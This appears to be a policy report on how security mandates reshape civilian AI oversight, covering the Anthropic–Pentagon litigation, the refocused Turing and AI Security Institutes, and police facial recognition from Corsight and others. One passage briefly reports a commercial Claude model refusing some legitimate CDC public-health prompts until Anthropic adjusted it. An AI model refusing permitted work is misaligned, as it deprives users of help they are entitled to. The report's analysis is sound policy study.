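Two courts reached opposite results, partly because the Pentagon had used two laws. Anthropic's appeal brief noted that the company had to challenge each designation separately (Anthropic, 2026). In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the wider bans and the designation made under the older procurement law. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

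On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarises the ruling as finding that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech.

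If a court treats refusing a contract clause as a business decision, the Constitution's protection of free speech gives other suppliers little help if they do the same. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November.

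### How a defence dispute reached civilian agencies

Trump's order applied to the whole government, so a disagreement about weapons and surveillance determined which software civilian offices could use. The health department disabled Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the Treasury and the housing finance agency stopped using it. The court record contains no complaint from any of them about the model's safety. Lin pointed out in the earlier *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that the ban would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website.

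Several of the affected agencies are regulators, including the housing finance agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. All three lost a resource, in a narrow sense, because of a dispute unrelated to their work. The loss was probably small because they could buy other models. They kept their powers, information and independence.

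The order was also not consistently enforced. By April, according to news reports cited in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, while the White House budget office was preparing rules for wider access.

Civilian agencies had an earlier and milder problem with Anthropic's safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Safeguards written for the general public can obstruct work in a disease laboratory, so a shared model needs different settings for different users, and someone has to check that each setting is appropriate.

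The lawsuit put the usage policy, the memorandum and months of negotiation into a public record that journalists and members of Congress could read. No regulator had published anything comparable about the government's use of Claude, and the record exists only because the company went to court.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

France made a similar purchase without a public dispute. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, which also has civilian customers. The armed forces, the ministry's directorates and associated bodies such as the aerospace research centre ONERA can use Mistral's models, software and services. The defence AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement, and the systems run on infrastructure under French control.

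The ministry's announcement emphasised sovereignty and listed no forbidden uses. The main limits come from the state. France has said it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, a position its defence ethics committee supported in 2021, and an independent commission reviews requests for intelligence surveillance. A minister could abandon the weapons policy without changing a law but would have to defend the decision in parliament, whereas Amodei has no such duty to the American public.

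Mistral would struggle to impose its own limits on how its models are used, because it has released several under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose. The French army could run those models without a contract. Publishing a model's weights helps outside testers but removes most of the developer's power to refuse a customer.

### Company limits in place of public ones

Company limits can apply where public oversight doesn't. A supplier can refuse to provide a model for a classified targeting system, over which a civilian regulator has no authority. The developer also knows the model's weaknesses better than most customers. Amodei is right that there is a gap in the oversight of surveillance, since collecting scattered public records on millions of people may be lawful even when AI can combine them into detailed profiles.

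Anthropic's limits were hard to enforce once the Pentagon was using its model. The company could not examine classified systems, as an inspector general can, to check whether the Pentagon obeyed the limits, so it could hardly have sued over a breach. By the time it refused further concessions, it had also given up most of its other restrictions in negotiations.

The limits also lack democratic authority because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but have no say over a company's terms of service. Another company might use the same power to refuse something that voters want. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is stronger against telephone approvals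 during an operation than against two prohibitions that both sides can read before signing.

A government can also usually find a more willing supplier. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude, so a company may have some leverage while its model remains in use. But if another supplier accepts the uses that one company refuses, the refusal only changes who gets the contract. Congress could write the two prohibitions into law, which would bind every supplier and give the Pentagon's inspector general a rule to enforce.

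## Civilian research and safety bodies given security tasks

A public research institute that gets most of its money from one government has less room to refuse that government's terms than Anthropic, which could refuse the Pentagon's and keep selling to other customers. In 2025 a British minister told two civilian AI bodies to concentrate on security. The United States changed the mandate of a similar body, and Japan changed the legal status of its main scientific council. None of these bodies regulates AI, but regulators and ministries use their research, tests and advice. Any losses would therefore be mainly in the bodies' resources and independence.

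### The Alan Turing Institute before the minister's letter

The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for data science and AI, a charity that universities set up with government money in 2015. Its ethics researchers have done much to support civilian oversight. They wrote the government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics in the public sector and worked with the data protection regulator on guidance about explaining AI decisions. They also helped the Council of Europe develop HUDERIA, the method that some Ukrainian public bodies use to assess risks to people's rights.

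The Alan Turing Institute was in difficulty before any minister asked it to serve defence. EPSRC (2024), the research council that funds it, published an expert panel's review of its first five years. The panel found "strong evidence" of high-quality research but, according to Times Higher Education, called the institute's governance a "hindrance" to its national role. The institute was already replacing a broad range of projects with a strategy called Turing 2.0, which had three "grand challenges": health, the environment, and defence and national security. Ethics was not one of them, so ethics researchers would have had to fit their work into one of the three or find other funding.

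### "Non-defence activity would need to be reoriented"

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, wrote to Doug Gurr, chair of the Alan Turing Institute. Kyle called British AI capabilities "critical" to national security and suggested an overhaul of the institute's leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. He also wrote that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. He wanted research that companies and single universities could not or would not do.

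On 10 July a junior minister, Feryal Clark, told parliament that the institute was "an independent organisation" and was handling the change internally, but the same answer confirmed that Kyle had proposed the new remit (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Packer's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* reports that the science department later defended its involvement by saying that the institute relies heavily on public funding, so it was "fair that we have some kind of input".

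That is a reasonable position for a funder, and governments often tell national institutes which problems matter most. Kyle's letter went further than naming a subject, because it also suggested who should lead the institute and warned about its funding. Staff told the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse because Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding. The institute receives £100 million from the government, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

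Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reports that the staff complaint also covered governance and internal culture, and that the Charity Commission began to assess it in August. Gurr replied that the institute would "step up at a time of national need" but that defence should not be its "sole focus". The institute set up a working group of government officials and its own staff. Work on health and the environment would continue where it matched the aims of the government and private funders, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she was leaving, saying that the reorganisation she had overseen was nearly complete.

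### What closed and what survived

The institute's reorganisation removed 78 projects from its portfolio. Computer Weekly describes them as closed, spun out or completed, and these outcomes affect oversight very differently. A completed project is no loss. A project that moves to a university may continue with the same people, though it may lose the institute's access to ministries. Only closures clearly reduce the supply of research, so it is impossible to tell from the combined total how much ethics work ended.

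In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would prevent the Alan Turing Institute's new cyber-defence programme from reducing the money for other AI research. Baroness Lloyd answered that health and the environment were still grand challenges, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). She did not give a budget for either or name any safeguard.

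Some work on checking AI continued with a defence purpose. In January 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst) examined what limits the supply of and demand for AI assurance, meaning services that check whether a system works as its makers say. Methods for testing a military system could also help a hospital. But any council or hospital could use the institute's public guidance for free, whereas assurance companies work for paying clients.

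Resources went to defence in the meantime. In July 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a post in a new centre for research on using AI in defence. An October advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offered a permanent post at up to £115,000 a year. It listed the environment, sustainability, defence and fundamental AI as areas of the institute's work, but not health. Job advertisements are weak evidence about budgets, and the omission of health may only reflect a shortened list.

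### The Turing Institute in late 2026

The pressure to specialise increased after Kyle left the science department. In April 2026 UKRI, the main public research funder, published a midterm review, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The review found scientific excellence but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It called for a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, less than a year after the institute's strategy had set out three challenges.

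UKRI's review also recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny", which implies that the institute once had outside scrutiny and lost it. This is the best evidence of weaker checks in the Turing case, because the funder thought a check was missing. However, the review's summary does not date the loss, which may have come before Kyle's letter.

The institute's new chief executive, George Williamson, previously ran the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spy agencies. The institute now focuses mainly on national resilience, which includes guarding critical systems and detecting state-backed disinformation, according to Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*. Williamson wants Britain to have some AI it can use without anyone's permission, because political and commercial pressures could cut off access to foreign systems. The US government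 had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June. The institute might build small, nationally owned models for start-ups.

One of Williamson's reasons, that Britain shouldn't depend only on systems that "we can't inspect or control", also applies to civilian oversight. Williamson mentioned health care as well as defence. If the institute opened a national model to the data protection regulator, the regulator could learn more about it than about an American model. The proposal doesn't specify who could inspect the model, and an institute with a security mission could have reasons to refuse the regulator access.

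Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that by the end of November an academic review had found "positive progress" on value for money.

Many of the closures would probably have happened without a security mandate, since the institute was already cutting the number of its projects and had been under criticism for years. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) blamed the institute's funding troubles and weak impact, and treated the complaints as those of staff who had lost their projects. Lord Vallance, a science minister, told parliament in September 2025 that the institute still needed to move from a broad portfolio to "a more focused model", according to Parallel Parliament. The institute could have met that need by focusing on health, or on testing the AI that public services buy. The government's letter is the best explanation for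 why it chose defence, and staff who objected that one subject was "too narrow" were disputing that choice.

A combined roadmap did not cause the British institute's shift towards defence, because Britain keeps its civilian and defence AI strategies separate. A ministry that controls a civilian institute's budget can move it towards defence by sending it a letter.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

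Kyle had already changed the remit of the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

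The institute had worked on bias before. In early 2024 it reported that an image generator, when asked for a poor white person, mostly produced non-white faces. Dropping bias reduces coverage, one of the four measures of oversight, though the institute could never order a company to fix anything. The change probably most affects officials who have no testers of their own. For example, a council that wants a chatbot to help with housing applications can no longer expect the state's best-equipped AI laboratory to test whether the model treats applicants with foreign names worse.

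In his letter, Kyle assigned bias to two other areas of the science department's work, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance. The challenge is a grant competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and opened in 2023 with about £400,000. On assurance, the department published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) in September 2025, which explores how to support a market of outside companies that check AI systems. Government work on bias therefore continued, but moved from public testers to a small grant scheme and private assessors. An assessor can test a system where a council will use it, which a national laboratory rarely does, but the assessor's client decides what is examined and whether to publish the result.

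The institute kept much of its earlier work. In his letter, Kyle kept risks that come from the models themselves, without a malicious user, within the institute's work, and he cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In March 2026 the institute was still researching loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights.

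The institute gained security partners. Its new criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute also assesses dual-use scientific capabilities with the defence ministry's laboratory and draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In October 2026 the institute, the cyber centre and the Cabinet Office jointly issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

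Despite these links, the institute went on publishing results of its model tests in 2026. The government has also published unflattering results about itself. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that AI tools found more than 1,300 security flaws in 18 departments under Project Dromos. The total is of little help to attackers, and members of parliament can ask about it next year. Openness about cyber tests doesn't replace the missing tests for bias, but it suggests that a security mandate doesn't necessarily end publication.

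The institute's independence is harder to judge, because it has been part of the government from the start. In September 2026 its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her dual role may let ministers hear test results sooner, but it could also make it uncomfortable for the institute to publish a result that contradicts her advice.

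The timing suggests other causes for the new name and remit. Kyle announced them three days after the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Politico's headline was that Britain was dancing to Vance's tune. Kyle instead cited a clear rise over 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security. Both explanations may be true. Better models would explain more work on cyber attacks and weapons, but not why work on bias had to stop. British ministers also wanted American AI companies to invest and to give the institute access to their models, so even if they had no interest in defence, they might have dropped a subject that the Trump administration disliked.

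### The American institute

The United States made a similar change but gave different reasons. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, the department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The center would also make voluntary testing agreements with companies, evaluate foreign models and oppose what the department considered unnecessary regulation of American technology abroad.

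Lutnick did not present this as putting security before freedom. In the announcement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Security was the centre's main subject, but he wanted to stop it being used as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

The centre also kept one kind of test for political bias. Its published evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek in autumn 2025 measured how often the company's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. A welfare office would need a different test to learn whether a model is unfair to disabled claimants.

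The American institute would probably have lost this work even without a security task, because the new Trump administration was cutting similar work from its other AI policies. Britain is a better test of the security mandate's effect because the same Labour government was in office before and after the British institute was renamed.

### Japan's scientists and military money

In Japan the dispute is about military research in general and is much older than the current AI plans. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists and advises the government, declared in 1950 that scientists would not do research for war, and made a similar declaration in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry began to offer research grants to universities, companies and public institutes, and the programme's budget rose from ¥300 million to ¥11 billion in two years.

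The council replied in March 2017 with its *Statement on Research for Military Security*, which reaffirmed the earlier declarations. It objected to the grant programme because the defence ministry's procurement agency chose projects with future equipment in mind and used its own staff rather than outside experts to monitor the research. The council asked universities to review such projects on technical and ethical grounds before they applied. It could not compel them to do so, but Hokkaido University gave up a defence grant in 2018.

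The defence ministry says that the grants pay for basic research that may also have civilian uses, and that researchers are free to publish their results. Publishing results addresses the concern about secrecy, but it does not settle who directs the work. The council demanded a review by each university, which would have added a civilian check to a defence programme that had only internal ones.

In 2020 Japan's prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of the 105 scholars nominated as members by the Science Council of Japan, and did not explain why. The governing party then pressed for the council to be reorganised. In June 2025 parliament passed a law that changes the council from a government body into a separate corporation in October 2026.

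The government says the council will become more independent, like academies in other countries, and will choose its members more openly. The law removes the prime minister's power over member appointments, which Suga had used. But the prime minister now appoints the council's auditors, and a panel in the Cabinet Office evaluates its work. Scientists objected that this gives the government a new way to influence what the council studies, and that the law weakens the guarantee of its funding. The council had asked for amendments before the vote.

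The law doesn't mention AI, require military research or withdraw the 2017 statement, and the dispute over members might have led to a similar law without any defence grants. It would be a stronger sign of lost independence if the statement were withdrawn after an auditor or evaluator objected to it. If the members revised it on their own, that would show only that Japanese scientists had changed their minds, as some probably have since Russia invaded Ukraine.

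### Does a security framing lower safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that it does, citing the UK institute as an example. Their model is Chauncey Starr's work on nuclear power, which separates measuring a risk from deciding how much of it is acceptable. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers express such limits as failure rates. On a common four-level scale, a safety function may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and up to once in ten at the weakest.

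AI has no agreed limits of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations fill the gap with tests of a model's general capabilities, which they compare to certifying a vehicle without knowing whether it will fly or drive. They also argue that the idea of an arms race with China makes fast adoption seem worth the danger. Armed forces then use systems that would not meet ordinary safety engineering standards, and the lower standard can spread to policing, border control and energy supply. A claim that a model is "safe" may mean only that it did not help with a weapon when tested.

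The British institute's record partly supports this. Bias usually harms people one at a time, while a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid could harm thousands at once. By dropping its work on bias and keeping its work on weapons, the institute moved towards the society-wide risks that, according to Starr, military organisations weigh most heavily. But Kyle also made fraud and child sexual abuse priorities, and these harm individuals too.

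The timing does not support the claim that security framing led the institute to its methods. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves cite an article on safety cases that the institute published in August 2024, six months before it dropped "safety" from its name. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and they object to AI developers' looser use of the term. If the institute's methods were too loose, they were already too loose before the name change.

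Tests of dangerous abilities can also make a government more cautious. A public report that a model can break into company networks gives a minister a reason to restrict the model. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection still applies when a hospital is deciding whether to use the same model, because the report wouldn't show how often it gives the wrong dose.

The American case fits their conclusion better than their explanation. Lutnick's promise that standards would no longer limit innovators suggests lower thresholds, but he blamed security for having raised them. The Turing Institute and the Science Council of Japan set no safety limits, so they cannot have lowered any. Testing the argument properly would require evidence that a body that approves systems for use, such as a medical device regulator or a police force's purchasing office, had accepted an error rate it previously refused.

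## Systems that moved between military, police and civilian use

A police force that buys face recognition must decide how many errors to accept, and its supplier may also sell to an army. Essex Police, in south-east England, uses software from a company that Israeli military intelligence has reportedly used in Gaza. Similar questions arise over a data company that serves British soldiers, police and hospitals, an army unit that gathered information on Dutch civilians, and camera networks in France and Serbia. In some cases the product itself moved between military, police and civilian users, while in others only a supplier or a method did.

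### Corsight in Gaza and Essex

Corsight AI, a private company in Tel Aviv, sells software that compares faces on video with a list of images. *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza*, a March 2024 New York Times report by Frenkel, describes how Israeli military intelligence brought the company in after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Officers first used the software to look for hostages, and later to find people with ties to Hamas at checkpoints and in drone footage. The report relies on anonymous Israeli officers, and the army declined to comment. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the American military academy West Point, cites a United Nations report of apparent face scans at a Gaza checkpoint, without identifying the supplier.

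One officer told Frenkel that the software struggled with grainy footage and sometimes flagged civilians as wanted militants. Soldiers also detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha for two days after a camera picked him out. The software had apparently recognised the right man, so an accuracy test would not have caught the mistake. He was wrongly on the wanted list because someone in his town had named him as a Hamas operative, and the army had no specific intelligence to support the claim.

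Essex Police chose its facial recognition system between January and July 2024. The force's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), which examines possible discrimination, confirms that the contractor Digital Barriers supplies it with Corsight's software. By February 2026 the force had used the system 76 times, scanned about 2.59 million faces and made 120 arrests. Byline Times' *Police Force Faces Backlash Over Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) reported Corsight's link to Gaza to British readers, crediting the Israeli outlet Shomrim. The force replied that its procurement had been "rigorous and competitive" and had covered data protection and security.

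There is no public evidence that Essex has the version used in Gaza, or that Corsight trained its software on Gaza footage. American government laboratories had tested a Corsight algorithm in 2022, before the war. The evidence therefore shows only that a supplier and a type of product moved from the army to the police.

### What the Essex checks asked

Several civilian checks applied in Essex, but none covered the supplier's military work. In the first stage of its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2024), Essex Police estimated that the system would affect 1,000 to 5,000 people. Its data protection adviser asked for a full assessment two weeks before the planned start. In the second stage, the force called the software's supplier "a third party" and entered "No risks identified" under data sharing, international transfers and additional risks. The force reviewed the document in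 March 2026, a year after the Byline Times article, and still did not mention Gaza.

The force may have complied with the law, which mainly covers what it does with people's data, not who else buys the product. The county's data ethics committee did not address other buyers either. The *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), published by ecda, the Essex data partnership that supports the committee, record questions about bias, the watchlist and the choice of sites, but none about military customers.

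Frenkel's report on the software's trouble with poor images appeared while Essex Police was choosing a supplier. In October 2024 the force's first false alert came from a low-resolution thumbnail on its watchlist, and Corsight set a minimum image quality only after that. A buyer who had asked Corsight how the software failed in Gaza might have set that limit earlier.

### What the Essex tests found

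Before deployment, the force relied on American test results that Corsight supplied and on a short trial with police officers. The trial suggested that the software was safe at a threshold of 45, the similarity score out of 100 at which it raises an alert. The force chose a stricter threshold of 55.

Independent tests later supported that caution. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras. At a match threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and about one in 57,000 with 1,800 images, which is close to the number Essex uses. At a threshold of 50 with the larger list, the laboratory judged the software inequitable because false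 alerts varied significantly between demographic groups and exceeded one in 1,000 for the worst-affected group.

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that a University of Cambridge study tested the software with 188 actors. For every 100 people of each race on the watchlist, it recognised about ten more Black people than white people, so a wanted white person is more likely to walk past unnoticed. Neither study found a significant racial difference in false alerts at 55.

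The two studies seem to contradict each other because the laboratory called the software equitable at the same setting. But the laboratory also found a gap, with the software recognising 94% of Black men and 86% of white men. The studies disagree mainly about whether chance could explain a difference of that size. The laboratory's sample included only 51 Black men and 86 white men, so a real difference could easily not be statistically significant.

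Essex Police stopped deploying live facial recognition on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. The public learned the reason in March 2026 from *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. In it, the regulator told every force to test routinely for bias. It also audited Essex and gave the force a "reasonable" level of assurance, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. After resuming, the force reported 57 arrests and no false matches in 22 deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*.

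Essex Police publishes more than most forces, but its figures conflict. In June 2026 its website gave the total for the first 76 deployments as "more than 108,000 faces", although Jennings records 39,401 on a single day. The force also attributes all four false alerts to poor images on its website, but according to Jennings, one involved an image more than twice the recommended file size, which the software matched with a score of 75. Anyone relying on the website would underestimate how often the cameras scan people and overestimate how far better images can prevent mistakes.

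Police use of face recognition is spreading. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office plans to increase the number of face recognition vans from 10 to 50 and to set up a national centre, Police.AI, that would build and test AI models. Local councils now use the technology too. *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (Liberty Investigates, 2026) found that North Tyneside and Preston each run more than 100 such cameras, partly against anti-social behaviour. This looks like function creep, since face recognition was first used to find wanted suspects.

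### Palantir in defence, policing and health

Palantir, which received early investment from the CIA's venture capital fund, first became known for its software for intelligence analysts and soldiers. Its products join records from separate databases so that staff can search and act on them in one place. The Ministry of Defence signed a £75 million agreement with the company in 2022 and awarded it a further contract worth about £240 million, without a competition, at the end of 2025. Bedfordshire Police has tested a Palantir system called Nectar, which combines the force's own records.

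Palantir began working for the NHS in March 2020, when it helped build a pandemic data store for a token £1. Ministers later gave it a longer contract, and the news site openDemocracy went to court, arguing that the government needed a new impact assessment. In 2021 the government promised to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond the pandemic. It then held an open competition for a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform. A group led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023, worth up to £330 million over seven years. Hospitals use the platform for tasks such as filling operating lists and planning discharges.

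The contract has substantial safeguards. Health bodies remain legally responsible for the data, and Palantir may process it only on their instructions. Palantir may not sell patient data or use it for its own purposes. Each hospital trust controls access to its own part of the platform, and IQVIA, a separate company, supplies the technology that masks patients' identities. NHS England, which runs the programme, publishes impact assessments.

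The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, opposes Palantir's contract with NHS England, partly because of the company's work for the Israeli military and American immigration enforcement. It fears that patients will tell their doctors less if they distrust the supplier. Campaigners also object that NHS England first published the contract with most of its pages wholly or partly blacked out, and that the national opt-out does not let patients keep their records off the platform. Another concern is that a hospital that has built its routines around one company's software will find it expensive to leave.

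No public evidence shows that patient records have passed to the police or the army through Palantir, and the contract forbids it. But each user is governed by different rules. General data protection law covers the hospitals, a separate part of the Data Protection Act covers the police, and the Ministry of Defence can claim exemptions. Journalists reported in 2025 that Nectar, a police pilot, could include details of people's health, race and political opinions, which are more sensitive than the pilot's purpose suggests. Each customer can examine its own installation, but no regulator is responsible for assessing how dependent the state as a whole has become on one supplier, or whether a dispute with one ministry could affect the others, as happened with Anthropic in the United States.

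### The Dutch army's pandemic unit

In March 2020 the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre to study the effects of the pandemic. The unit worked within the Netherlands, using methods similar to those soldiers use on missions abroad, where they analyse local media and public opinion to predict unrest. It collected information from social media and other open sources about protest groups and false claims about the virus. According to the newspaper NRC, its reports also went to the police.

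Dutch law should have prevented a Dutch army unit from processing what civilians had written. The armed forces normally act inside the country only when civilian authorities ask them to, and intelligence work belongs to services with their own law and independent supervisors. The unit was not such a service and had no request that covered the work, so it also had no basis in data protection law for processing civilians' writing.

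Despite these rules, the unit had been operating for about eight months when NRC exposed it in November 2020. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted its work within weeks. The ministry's own data protection officer concluded in 2021 that the unit had broken privacy law, and in January 2023 an independent commission under the law professor Jan Brouwer found that it had never had a legal basis.

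Oversight worked here, because the minister stopped the practice and two investigations publicly ruled against the army. But a newspaper started the process, and the final ruling came more than two years after the unit stopped. In 2025 the defence ministry sought wider powers, consulting on a military readiness bill that would let the armed forces process some personal data for training and preparation. If parliament adopts such a law with clear limits, soldiers will know what they may do, but some of what the commission criticised could become lawful.

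### Algorithmic video surveillance in France

French algorithmic video surveillance moved from civilian to police use. The software analyses camera footage for events such as a crowd forming or a person entering a closed area, without using facial recognition. Wintics, a Paris company whose software cities had used to count bicycles and cars, became the main supplier for a security trial at the 2024 Olympics.

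Parliament authorised the trial in a law of May 2023. The law allowed the police and transport operators to look for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, fires, weapons and people on the ground, at large sporting and cultural gatherings. It banned face recognition, gave the CNIL a supervisory role, required an independent evaluation and set an end date of 31 March 2025.

The evaluation committee, led by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in January 2025 that the software was fairly good at spotting people in closed areas or moving in the wrong direction, but had trouble counting dense crowds and did badly at detecting fires and falls. In the national railway's test for abandoned objects, it raised 270 alerts, of which 62% were false and only 21 were useful to staff.

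Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police chief, had already told members of parliament in September 2024 that he favoured extending the trial. Parliament added an extension to a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put the trial into its law for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. No court has ruled that 21 useful alerts out of 270 were too few to justify an extension.

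The law's safeguards applied to the trial but not to older software the police were already using. In 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the police had used software from the Israeli company BriefCam for years without telling the CNIL. The CNIL investigated, found one unlawful use of face recognition, and in December 2024 ordered the interior ministry to bring its use of such software into line with the law.

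### Serbia's cameras

The Serbian interior ministry signed an agreement with the Chinese company Huawei in 2017 for a "safe city" system, which Huawei sells to cities for managing traffic and fighting crime. In early 2019 the minister and the police director announced 1,000 cameras with face recognition at 800 places in Belgrade. Huawei had described the project on its website in more detail than the ministry had given the public. It removed the page after the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, wrote about it.

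Serbia's data protection law required an impact assessment. The ministry submitted one, but in November 2019 the data protection commissioner found that it did not meet the legal requirements. The finding helped prevent the ministry from openly using live face recognition, but it did not stop the purchase of cameras.

In 2021 the ministry then proposed a law on internal affairs that would have allowed biometric surveillance in public places. The government withdrew it after protests from rights groups and criticism from European politicians, and withdrew a second draft in December 2022. In 2024 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), a group of journalists, estimated that the network had about 8,000 cameras. That figure counts all the cameras the police could use, whether or not they identify faces.

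In 2026 no Serbian statute appeared to expressly authorise live face recognition in public places. Residents cannot tell from the street whether a camera could recognise faces after a software change, so they depend on the ministry's word or on an inspection. They gained more reason for doubt in December 2024, when Amnesty International reported that the authorities had used tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock the phones of journalists and activists. The quickest visible sanction came from this foreign supplier, which stopped some Serbian customers from using its products two months later.

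### Which cases come to light

All these cases are public because somebody exposed them or a law required publication. They are a poor sample of all transfers between military, police and civilian users, because how a case enters the sample is related to what one wants to measure (selection bias).

A country can look worse because more is known about its systems. If ten systems moved from the army to the police in each of two countries, and journalists uncovered five in the first and one in the second, the first would look five times worse. France's 270 alerts are public because parliament demanded an evaluation, and a country without such a rule would have no comparable figure to report.

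The bias also affects how serious the cases look. Harmless transfers seldom make news, so the known cases may be worse than average, but the most secret transfers also go unreported, which has the opposite effect. These examples can therefore show how a particular check failed, such as an impact assessment that omitted a supplier's military work, but not how often transfers do harm.

Britain's data protection regulator audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Five forces is a small sample, but the regulator chose it, which makes it better evidence than cases that became known through leaks.

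The cases also provide little evidence about combined roadmaps. Britain and France plan civilian and defence AI separately, and Serbia's strategy has no declared military programme, yet suppliers and software moved between sectors in all three countries. Separate roadmaps do not prevent this movement, although combined ones might make it more frequent.

### How governments responded to exposure

| Case | Who brought the facts to light | What stopped | What continued |
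|---|---|---|---|
| Corsight in Essex | Journalists, the force's own tests and the regulator | Deployments, for more than six months | Deployments with new image settings |
| Palantir in Britain | Contract notices, a lawsuit and journalists | Nothing, but the government promised to consult | Defence, police and health contracts |
| Dutch army unit | A newspaper | The unit's work | Efforts to widen the army's data powers |
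| French video surveillance | The official evaluation, and journalists for BriefCam | The Olympic trial, when its legal basis lapsed in 2025 | A new trial until the end of 2027 |
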